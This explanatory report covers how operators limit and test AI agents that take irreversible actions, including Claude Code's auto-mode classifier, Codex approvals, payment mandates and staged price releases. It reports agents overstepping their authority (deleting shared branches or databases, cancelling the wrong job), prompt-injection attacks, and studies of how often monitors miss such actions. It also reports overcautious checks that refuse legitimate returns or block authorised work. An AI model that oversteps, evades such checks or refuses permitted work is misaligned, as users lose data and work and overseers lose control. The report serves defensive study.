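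The operator then gives each action a class from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible) and records how long recovery would remain possible, who could carry it out and the worst plausible loss.

After that, the operator removes any access the agent doesn't need. An agent that corrects prices needs the product list and the supplier's costs, but not customers' addresses or the refund tool. IMDA advises operators to block a tool in the system itself instead of telling the agent not to use it. The agents at Replit and PocketOS both had written instructions that should have prevented the deletions. Access can also be temporary. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the system can use passwords and keys while it sets up the work environment but removes them before the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

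Some of the remaining actions can be made easier to undo. The agent can work on a copy of the price list. A delete command can mark a record as deleted and keep it for 30 days, which is called soft deletion. An outbox can hold each email for half an hour before sending it. Sending the email is still irreversible, but the agent now only places it in the outbox, and anyone with access can remove it during that half hour. These measures work only if the agent can't permanently delete the records or skip the delay, and if someone checks before the time runs out.

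Only then does the operator choose a rule for each action. The table shows a possible policy for the shop.

| Action | Preparation | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read orders and stock levels | Hide customer details the agent doesn't need | Runs |
| Edit an unpublished listing | Keep the previous version | Runs |
| Delete an unpublished listing | Keep it for 30 days | Runs |
| Send a routine delivery notice | Hold it in an outbox | Waits 30 minutes |
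| Email a file to a customer | Save it as a draft | Needs approval |
| Refund a customer | Allow refunds only to the original card | Runs up to €50 a day in total, then needs approval |
| Order stock | Choose a supplier that accepts cancellations | Needs approval |
| Give someone administrator rights | None | Forbidden |
| Permanently delete customer records | None | Forbidden |

If nobody responds, an action set to wait goes ahead when the delay ends, while an action that needs approval doesn't run. Waiting is suitable if the owner could accept the worst result, such as a delivery notice going to the wrong customer. A large payment should be denied if nobody answers, and IMDA likewise recommends denying actions by default when the approver can't be reached. If a thief is using an account, the agent should lock it without waiting for an answer.

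IMDA's framework describes how Dayos, a business software company, followed a similar procedure. Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by the severity of a mistake, its reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it finds the cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include changes to live systems and security settings.

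Dayos counts access requests among the fully reversible 60%, which looks doubtful. A reviewer checks a sample of this group every two weeks. An administrator can revoke access in seconds, but if the agent grants it to the wrong person, that person may have up to two weeks to copy confidential files.

The operator also has to decide how long an approval lasts. In CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, approval to edit files expires at the end of the session, while approval of a shell command can be permanent for a project. This seems the wrong way round, since a shell command can do much more damage than an edit. CodeBuddy partly compensates by asking again if a later command looks suspicious, even if it matches one the user has approved.

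### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode is a permission policy that Anthropic has built into Claude Code, and it is now the default for interactive sessions. It replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks an action before it runs. Anthropic describes the order in which Claude Code decides:

1. The user's own rules come first. A deny rule blocks a matching action, and an allow rule usually lets it through. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to let the agent run any program, such as one that permits every Python command.
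2. Actions that only read run without review, and so do edits to files in the project folder, apart from some protected files.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

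Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude can edit files in the project folder freely because people can review the edits through version control. Claude Code's checkpoints can also rewind most of these edits.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to allow an action it would otherwise block, and the contents because they might include hidden instructions from an attacker. Without this material, the classifier can't always determine where the agent got a piece of information. If the agent tries to cancel job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

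In the original design, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs on the side of blocking. If it would block the action, it evaluates the same information again, reasoning step by step. It judges what an action would do, whatever the command looks like, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier examines the script's contents.

Several incidents at Anthropic influenced the rules. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the shared server as well. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. Both users gave the agent a goal but didn't authorise the particular action it chose, so the classifier should block both actions.

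Many of the actions the classifier blocks by default are hard or impossible to undo, such as permanently destroying files that existed before the session, overwriting the history of a shared repository, deleting large amounts of cloud storage, and changing a live database's structure. The agent may delete jobs it created earlier in the same session, since nobody else is likely to depend on them. For some commands that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code first checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier can therefore block a command in a folder with uncommitted work but allow it in a folder without any.

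Other actions are blocked for reasons that have little to do with whether they can be undone. For example, the agent may not disable a test that protects a login page. A developer could restore the test in seconds, but an insecure change could reach customers while the test is off.

The user can override many of these blocks, but only by naming the action and what makes it dangerous. To allow a force-push (which overwrites the shared history), for example, the user also has to name the branch. The permission normally covers one action. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier enforces them. But in a long session, Claude Code may shorten the conversation and lose that message, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

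The classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, even at the user's request, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A user who wants to send them anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. An absolute rule is sensible here because nobody can take back a disclosure.

Bringing in a person after repeated blocks works only if someone is there. In the original design, an unattended run ended when it reached the limit on blocks. In the current version, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent continues. This avoids losing a night's work over one mistaken block, but it also gives a confused agent more chances to find a harmful action that the classifier allows. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

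### Codex's two settings

OpenAI divides the permissions for Codex into two settings, which an operator can combine in different ways. The sandbox mode determines what the agent's commands can do, and the approval policy determines when the agent must ask for approval.

| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | On request | The agent reads files and asks before it edits, runs commands or goes online |
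| Read-only | Never ask | The agent only reads, for example in an automatic code check |
| Can write in the project folder | On request | The agent edits and runs commands in the folder, and asks before it edits elsewhere or goes online |
| Can write in the project folder | Never ask | The agent works in the folder but can't ask to go beyond it |
| No sandbox | Never ask | The agent can do anything the user's account allows |

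Keeping the settings separate shows that an agent that never asks isn't necessarily dangerous. In the second row it can't change anything, while in the last row it could delete the user's files or send them to a stranger.

The starting permissions that Codex recommends also depend on reversibility. It recommends letting the agent write in the project folder if the folder is under version control, and read-only mode if it isn't. Even in a writable folder, the hidden folder that holds Git's history stays read-only, so a sandboxed command can't delete the earlier versions along with the files. In the September 2026 accident with the 48,000 deleted files, the agent's clean-up script damaged the Git history.

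For connected apps, Codex always asks for approval before using a tool that its maker has labelled destructive. It can also ask about tools labelled as having other side effects. An operator should still check how each important tool is labelled, because makers' labels are a poor guide to what can be undone.

Users can have a second agent answer approval requests for them. OpenAI calls this Auto-review and says it changes only who reviews a request, not what the sandbox allows. The reviewing agent can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions, needs clear authorisation from the user for high-risk ones, and refuses critical ones. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, it sees the main agent's visible messages and relevant tool results. This lets it check where a job number came from, but also means that an attacker's text can reach it.

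After three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the agent's current turn. The user can then approve one of the refused actions. The approval covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer still checks the retry.

Claude Code and Codex can treat the same command differently. Suppose an agent uses a shell command to delete an uncommitted file in the project folder. In Codex's usual setting, the command runs inside the sandbox without review. In Claude Code's auto mode, with the sandbox off, the command goes to the classifier, which should block it if the file existed before the session and nobody asked for the deletion. Codex users can largely avoid losing work this way by committing it first, as OpenAI recommends.

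### Limits on an agent that spends money

An agent that buys stock for a shop can't place its orders in a sandbox, so its operator has to limit how much it can spend, where and on what.

A spending cap should apply to a period as well as to each order. With a cap of €100 per order and no daily cap, an agent stuck in a loop could place 50 orders and spend €5,000. If the owner can afford to lose €300, the daily cap should be €300, because every order that day might be wrong and non-returnable.

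Limits on sellers and product categories can also make purchases easier to undo. The owner could allow only suppliers that accept cancellations, and exclude custom-made goods and non-refundable travel. The agent could then have a higher spending cap, because the shop would usually get most of the money back.

A single-use payment credential is a card number or digital token that works for only one payment. The issuer can also tie it to one seller and a maximum amount. If a shop leaks the credential after the payment, a thief can't use it again. It also helps prevent the duplicate payments that can follow a rollback, as long as the agent can't request a second credential by itself.

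None of these limits establishes what the user asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the request in digitally signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that process the payment. Each can be open, containing only the user's conditions, or closed, covering one specific purchase.

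Under AP2, a user who is present reviews and approves the final checkout. If the user is not present, they sign open mandates beforehand, for instance for a laptop under €1,000 from one of three shops. The agent then finds a laptop and creates the closed mandates itself. According to the payments company Eco, before the shop takes the money, it checks that the checkout matches the one it created, and both sides get receipts they can use in a dispute.

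Mastercard worked with Google to develop a related system, Verifiable Intent, which keeps a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised. Linas explains in a newsletter on financial technology that the user's conditions can include a maximum amount, a list of permitted sellers, product categories and a budget for a period. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards, reports that both AP2 and Verifiable Intent have been contributed to the alliance.

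Signed instructions can stop an agent from exceeding its limits and help establish afterwards who authorised what. They don't make a payment easier to reverse, and they don't help if the agent meets every signed condition but buys a laptop that can't run the user's software.

IMDA describes a payroll agent that needs similar authorisation. Before each monthly run, the director of human resources at the data company Terminal 3 issues a signed credential that states which employees' records the agent may use and the maximum total for the bank transfer. Special hardware blocks anything outside these limits. The agent sees reference codes instead of salaries and account numbers, so it cannot leak them.

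Under the strictest arrangement, each approval covers one exact order. Suppose the owner approves an order for 100 lamps at €40 each, delivered to the warehouse. The ordering software stores these details with the approval and compares them with the final order just before paying. If the agent has changed the quantity or the supplier has raised the price to €42, the approval lapses and the owner has to review the order again.

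An older version of AP2 lists the products, destination, amount and currency among the details that the user signs. An operator should add the cancellation terms, because the same lamps at the same price are a riskier purchase if the supplier no longer takes them back. The approval should also expire after a short time and work only once, so that an agent restored from a checkpoint can't use it again. Small changes in the buyer's favour, such as a lower delivery charge, don't need a new approval, because an owner who sees too many requests may be tempted to approve them unread.

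### Releasing 200 new prices

The shop owner's agent has calculated new prices for 200 products, and it may have made the same mistake in all of them, such as leaving out tax. Suppose each price is €20 too low, each product sells four units an hour, and it takes two hours for someone to notice and reset the prices. The loss per product is then:

4 units an hour × €20 × 2 hours = €160

If the agent releases all 200 prices at once, the owner risks €32,000. If it releases five first and waits two hours before continuing, the owner risks €800. The same calculation gives the largest batch the owner can afford:

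products per batch = acceptable loss ÷ (units sold per hour × error per unit × hours until reset)

The table shows how the batch size changes if the owner is willing to lose €800.

| What changes | Loss per product | Largest batch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €160 | 5 |
| The error is at most €5 a unit | €40 | 20 |
| Someone resets the prices after 15 minutes | €20 | 40 |
| Both of these | €5 | 160 |
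| The low price triples sales | €480 | 1 |

The owner can keep errors small by limiting how far the agent may move a price in one step. An automatic alarm for unusually low margins can help someone reset the prices sooner. The last row is a real danger because bargain hunters share pricing mistakes online. The shop's software could pause each product after eight sales at the new price, which would limit the loss to €160 per product even if nobody was watching.

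Releasing five products every two hours would take more than three days. If the first batch goes well, the owner can increase the batch size, for example to 15, then 45, then 135. The owner could in theory lose €21,600 on the last batch, but a mistake that affects every product should have shown up by then. The first five should come from different suppliers and tax categories, because a mistake that affects only one supplier's products won't appear in a batch without them. A mistake in a single product may slip through, but it would cost only about €160.

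Staged release also costs money if the old prices are wrong. Suppose the supplier's increase has left them €1 too low. While 195 products wait for two hours, the shop sells 1,560 units at the old prices and loses €1,560. Staging reduces the loss from a shared mistake by €31,200, so it pays on average only if the chance of such a mistake is at least 5%. If the old prices are only 10 cents too low, the threshold falls to 0.5%. Even when the chance is below the 5% threshold, a small shop might choose to lose €1,560 for certain if a loss of €32,000 would close it down.

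The owner can write the permission rules from these numbers. The agent may draft any number of prices. It may release up to five at a time, each within €20 of the old price, once the previous batch has been live for two hours without an alarm. Larger batches, bigger changes and any price below cost need approval. The shop's software has to count products across all the agent's calls, since otherwise the agent could release all 200 in 40 quick calls of five. The agent must also not be able to change the alarm, the waiting time or the limits.

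### Official and industry guidance

Singapore's government launched IMDA's framework at the World Economic Forum on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

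In the May 2026 version, IMDA recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, including irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. It also recommends checkpoints for high-stakes decisions and unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice as long as normal. It suggests letting users set their own thresholds, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

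An operator can let a customer-service agent send standard messages after a delay and require approval for messages that contain a promise, a refund or an attachment. This makes more sense than requiring approval for every message, which would produce 300 requests a day for an agent that sends 300 emails a day. IMDA acknowledges that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale.

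IMDA also wants organisations to check whether their approvers are paying attention. If someone hardly ever rejects a request, or answers within a second or two, the approvals may be a formality. Requests should be short and state the risk, and organisations can require approvers to give a written reason when the action is high-risk.

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a 2025 Partnership on AI report with authors from universities, civil society and companies including OpenAI and Microsoft, puts more weight on automatic monitoring. A monitoring system watches the agent as it works and stops it or calls a person when something looks wrong. How much an agent needs this depends on the stakes, how reversible its actions are, and what its design lets it do, such as choose its own tools or remember earlier sessions.

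The Partnership on AI report counts financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending communications as irreversible. This list is a useful warning but too coarse for a permission policy, because overwriting a file under version control can be undone, unlike overwriting the only copy. IMDA's list is very similar but not independent, since IMDA refers readers to the Partnership on AI report for further examples.

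A monitor has to check payments before they go out, because if it detects a wrong payment a minute later, it can only prevent the next one. Partnership on AI therefore recommends checks before, during and across an agent's steps, but warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

Srikumar, who leads the organisation's work on AI safety and co-wrote the report, later argued that operators who rely on limits alone assume they can predict how an agent will fail, and that monitoring is for the failures they can't predict. The comparison command that emptied a live database in July 2026 caused this kind of unpredicted failure.

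### When strict rules lead people to switch protection off

A strict policy doesn't protect users who have turned it off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened among Codex users. Some switched to full access, with no sandbox and no approvals. Others wrote rules that were far too broad, and a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent run practically anything. One user had given the agent standing permission to start a second copy of Codex without any protection. Others approved commands they didn't understand.

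Anthropic found similar habits among Claude Code users. In its data from before auto mode became the default, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users had at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

These figures come from companies that were promoting automatic review as the solution, and they don't show that all these users were careless. Turning off the prompts is reasonable in a disposable container with no passwords and no access to live systems. OpenAI suggests running Codex without its own sandbox if a container already provides the isolation. But the use of such containers probably doesn't explain most of the 62%.

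A milder policy can stop more harmful actions than a strict one if fewer users switch it off. Suppose a strict policy stops 90% of harmful actions when it is on, but 40% of users switch it off, so it stops only 54% overall. If a milder policy stops 80% when it is on and only 5% of users switch it off, it stops 76% overall. These numbers are invented, but an operator can count how many users have turned off the protection and should do so before making the rules stricter.

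The objection is strongest against approval prompts for actions that are easy to undo. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user. The automatic reviewer refused only seven of them, and in four of those cases the agent found a safer way by itself, which left three questions for a person. People are more likely to think about each question when they get three than when they get 720.

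OpenAI advises users who get too many approval requests to adjust the sandbox first, for example by adding a scratch folder the agent often needs or allowing one specific test command instead of every Python command. A company can also remove the most dangerous options. Internally, OpenAI requires Codex to run in a sandbox, allows known internet destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. If such rules block too much ordinary work, employees may turn to another agent that the company doesn't control.

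Limits on the few actions that could ruin the business should not depend on the agent's settings. Claude Code's deny rules still apply when a user has turned off permission prompts, but they don't cover other programs. A spending cap at the bank and a 48-hour delay on deletions at the hosting company apply to every agent the business uses, whatever mode the user has chosen.

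## Testing whether approvals and automatic checks stop irreversible mistakes

An approval prompt or an automatic check can fail by missing a harmful action or by blocking an acceptable one (a false alarm). Neither the miss rate nor the false alarm rate is very informative alone, because a check that blocks everything never misses a harmful action.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that compared how well people and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode catch dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

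The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

Using both checks together would have helped very little. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier wrongly allowed, so equally inattentive people approving what it lets through would catch about one in 20 of its misses.

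The experiment has several limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, which it was about to make the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a real agent's mistakes often look like sensible steps. The experiment measured only misses, so it doesn't show how many harmless commands either side would have blocked.

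These limits probably don't explain the whole gap, because independent studies also find that people approve actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than others.

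Approvals can miss irreversible mistakes partly because prompts often leave out important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions ran with automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative; for example, it might name a script without saying what the script would do. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that prompts show more clearly whether an action can be reversed, and that software not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue.

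### When people do better

Claude Code users refuse only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The difference suggests that people think harder about one substantial question than about many small ones, although there are other possible explanations. Most single actions are harmless, and users may reject a plan because they dislike the design. An operator could ask for approval of a plan that names every irreversible action, and block any irreversible action the plan omits.

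People also did much better in a simulation with fewer prompts and plainer wording. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through 18 scripted actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people asked to approve each action separately blocked about 60% of those seven actions, but 12 of them let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet.

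In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. Participants blocked only 54% of the overreaching actions. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions, mainly because they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

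More than a third of the actions in this simulation overreached, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Anthropic's experiment had one dangerous command per session. The share of mistakes that people catch depends on how rare the mistakes are and how clearly the prompt describes them, so an operator can't assume that the rate from a study will apply to their own system.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes tests of a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

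### How often the classifier is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that overstepped what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because it consists of actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later.

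In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

The classifier could miss fewer overreaching actions if users accepted more interruptions. Its quick first stage alone missed 6.6% of overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower second stage reduced false alarms to 0.4% but let more overreaching actions through. For a command that could delete a live database, an operator might reasonably prefer the first stage alone.

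Independent researchers found much higher miss rates when the user's request was vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code maintenance tasks with deliberately unclear scope, and auto mode missed 81% of the overreaching actions. One reason is that the agent made 36.8% of all changes by editing files in the project folder, which auto mode's classifier never checked. Of the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70% of the overreaching ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

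*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks in November with newer versions of three products. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 overreaching actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the products judge the same actions again.

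| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Of the 143 overreaching actions, 132 broke only rules that were not in the request or anything the agent had read. A careful person with the same information might have approved them too, so the high miss rates reflect missing instructions at least as much as poor judgement. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no overreaching actions in 384 runs. But Yang and colleagues took those limits from the answer key, and a real user may forget to state one.

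Codex's reviewer also treated reversibility as a substitute for authorisation. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and medium-risk, but approved 16 of them. For 15 of those 16, it mentioned in its reasons that the action was reversible, limited or small.

### Evidence from real sessions and attacks

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

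These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode produced 63 seriously harmful sessions, but the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 auto mode sessions. The percentages would then be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the number of seriously harmful sessions was the same. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may work on riskier systems. On its own, the comparison is weak evidence that auto mode is safer.

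Tests with deliberate attacks gave better results than tests with vague requests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement held for attacks Anthropic had not seen.

In another test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude through malicious text succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded with auto mode off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

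### Judging a command by its effects

A check that reads only the command can't detect what the command's script will do. The same command to clear old files and rebuild a program may delete only temporary files in one project but delete the source code and its history in another. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shall We Approve?* with 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a "safe twin" that had the same request and command but a harmless script.

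Without any check, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With auto mode, using another company's model as the classifier, 62.7% did. Caper, the researchers' own system, first runs the command in a sandbox without network access. A reviewing model then reads a short report of what changed, and the system either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 1% of the safe twins. Without the report, the same reviewing model blocked 62% of the twins.

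Being able to restore the earlier state also improves the check, because the reviewer can see what damage a command does before deciding whether to allow it. This takes about half a second per allowed command. Wu, Chen and colleagues also tested a system that shows the agent its changes afterwards and lets it decide whether to undo them. The agent undid them in only 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm. An undo command is therefore much less useful if the agent that made the mistake decides when to use it.

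This method doesn't work for payments or emails, because running the action to check it would already do the harm. It could also approve a script that waits a week before deleting anything.

### Blocking actions that have no way back

*POLAR*, the system that blocks calls without a good enough undo sequence, relies on rules that a person writes for each tool. In a rule, the person can specify an exact inverse, a condition under which the change can be reversed, or a compensating action and the loss it leaves. They can also mark the tool as using up something irreplaceable or affecting someone outside the system, in which case the step scores 0.

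If the author's confidence in a rule is 0.95 and rebooking a flight loses 10% of its value, the step scores 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, which is above the threshold of 0.80. At a 20% loss, the step scores 0.76 and the system refuses the call. The system never carries out the undo steps, so a good score doesn't prove that recovery would work.

Four models did better on the simulated airline tasks, gaining 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. Five of the six models did worse on the retail tasks, where GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. In a later comparison limited to matching runs that had finished without errors, four models had lower retail scores and the other two showed no change.

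The retail losses may well come from refusing legitimate requests. Among the retail tools, the system most often refused those for returning and exchanging delivered goods, because they affect someone outside the shop. Customers have good reason to ask for returns and exchanges, and a shop needs them to compensate for its own mistakes. The two models with the best retail scores lost the most, probably because an agent that usually gets things right loses more when a check stops it from acting.

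The airline gains are not evidence that the search for an undo sequence works. In one test, the system accepted only exact inverses. The airline rules contained none, so it refused almost every change. The score still rose by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Weak agents may do better just because most of their changes are blocked.

The system blocked 1,745 calls in total, and nobody determined which of them would have been harmful.

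### Replaying recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi tested their classes on 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on tasks such as banking and retail. The agent encountered planted malicious instructions in 949 runs. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and the researchers could link 29 of the successful attacks to a particular action. They also counted how often different rules would have required approval.

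| Rule | Attack actions that need approval (of 29) | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only for high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask for anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web pages as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard asks for approval of R2 to R4 actions, including calls that could leak data the agent has already read. All 11 additional attack actions depend on treating a web request as a possible data leak.

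The guard produced nine more approval requests in ordinary runs than the simple write rule. Only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a prompt. Adopting the classes may therefore not reduce interruptions for operators unless a spending limit or backup lets more actions run automatically.

Asking for approval also doesn't guarantee that an attack fails. If people refused 13.6% of the requests, as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop about four of the 29 attacks. If they refused 60%, as in Yan's simulation, they would stop about 17. For actions that could leak data, it is safer to refuse unapproved destinations automatically.

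### Missed actions and false alarms in 10,000 commands

The table applies the published rates to an invented example in which an agent runs 10,000 commands, of which 20 are harmful and five of those 20 are irreversible. The rates come from studies that covered different kinds of harmful action, so the table shows rough magnitudes, not a ranking.

| Check | Harmful commands missed (of 20) | Irreversible ones missed (of 5) | Acceptable commands blocked |
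|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| A person, at the testers' rate | 17.3 | 4.3 | Up to 300, if 3% of refusals are all mistaken |
| Classifier, planted commands | 2.2 | 0.6 | 40 |
| Classifier, real overreach | 3.4 | 0.9 | 40 |
| Classifier, vague requests (13 of 24 missed) | 10.8 | 2.7 | Unknown |

Even a low false alarm rate produces more false alarms than real catches when harmful commands are rare. At the rates for real overreach, the classifier would block about 17 harmful commands and 40 acceptable ones. If only two commands in 10,000 were harmful, about 96% of its blocks would be false alarms. A person reviewing the blocked commands might then soon start approving them all.

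Undo and checking work best together. Suppose people notice and reverse nine out of ten of the restorable mistakes, and the classifier misses 17% of every kind. The average number of lasting mistakes would then be:

- 20 with neither protection
- 6.5 with undo alone
- 3.4 with the classifier alone
- 1.1 with both
- 0.3 with both, if the agent also has no access to the five irreversible actions

With both protections in place, most of the remaining risk comes from irreversible actions, so removing the agent's access to those actions helps more than a somewhat better classifier would.

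### Tests for a particular deployment

An operator can measure most of these rates on a test copy with the same permissions as the live system.

| Test | What to do | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions | Try each one by every route, including file edits, scripts and direct calls to a service | Any route works |
| Planted mistakes | Give the check harmful actions and a safe twin of each | It blocks both or neither |
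| Vague requests | Run the same task with and without stated limits | The agent oversteps when the limits are missing |
| Human approval | Plant a harmful request early in a session and another after 50 prompts | People catch fewer later on |
| Failed check | Switch off the checking model or make it return no answer | The action runs anyway |

An operator needs 59 different tests without a single miss to be 95% confident that a check misses fewer than 5% of one kind of action. Repeating each test also matters because a check can give different results for the same action. Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code's classifier three times on the same 24 overreaching actions, and it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

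False alarms need as much attention as misses. When Yang and colleagues replaced the model in Claude Code's classifier with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, the classifier's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one. But the new model had refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

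The operator should also test the agent in the mode it will run in. Interactive Claude Code sessions start in auto mode, but according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions launched through the developer kit start in manual mode. The operator should repeat the tests after every change to the model, tools or permissions.

### A timed recovery drill

A recovery drill tests whether people can undo a mistake before the recovery window closes. For a price list, it could go like this:

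1. On a copy of the shop, have the agent overwrite a column of prices. Don't tell the person on duty when this will happen.
2. Have a colleague make an unrelated change afterwards.
3. Record when someone notices the mistake, when they reach a person who is allowed to fix it, and when the old prices are back.
4. Check that every wrong price is gone and that the colleague's change is still there.
5. Restart the agent from its last checkpoint and check that it doesn't repeat a payment or message.

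Step 4 needs two separate checks because restoring the old state can erase someone's later work. Waghmare and Sufi also tested cases where the backup failed before the agent acted. Their system withheld the edit each time, and an operator's system should do the same.

Noticing the mistake may be the slowest part of recovery. If an agent deletes a database at 18:00 on Friday and nobody notices until 9:00 on Monday, a 48-hour recovery window has already closed. In that case, the operator needs a weekend alarm or a longer window, because a faster restore would not help.

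An operator can't fully test compensation on a copy, because it depends on other people. The shop owner could order a cheap item from each important supplier, cancel it, and record how long the refund takes and how much of the payment is missing. If a supplier refuses the cancellation, the owner knows to require approval for orders from that supplier.

### What nobody seems to have measured in live commerce

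Nearly all of these measurements come from coding agents or simulations. The participants in Yan's study could approve a $12 insurance policy without spending any money. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) describes tests in which assistants order goods from a simulated shop for a simulated user. POLAR also used simulated customers.

Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, came closer to a shopper's actual decision by asking 15 people to play a shopper and decide whether an agent should buy an item, ask first or not buy it. The cases differed in whether the item was returnable, its price, how much was known about it and how urgent the purchase was. The 16 models tested often chose to buy when the people would have wanted them to ask, even when the models had noted that important information was missing. The people also disagreed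 with each other, so one approval rule is unlikely to suit every customer. However, the purchases were hypothetical, and two of the 15 people had co-written the study.

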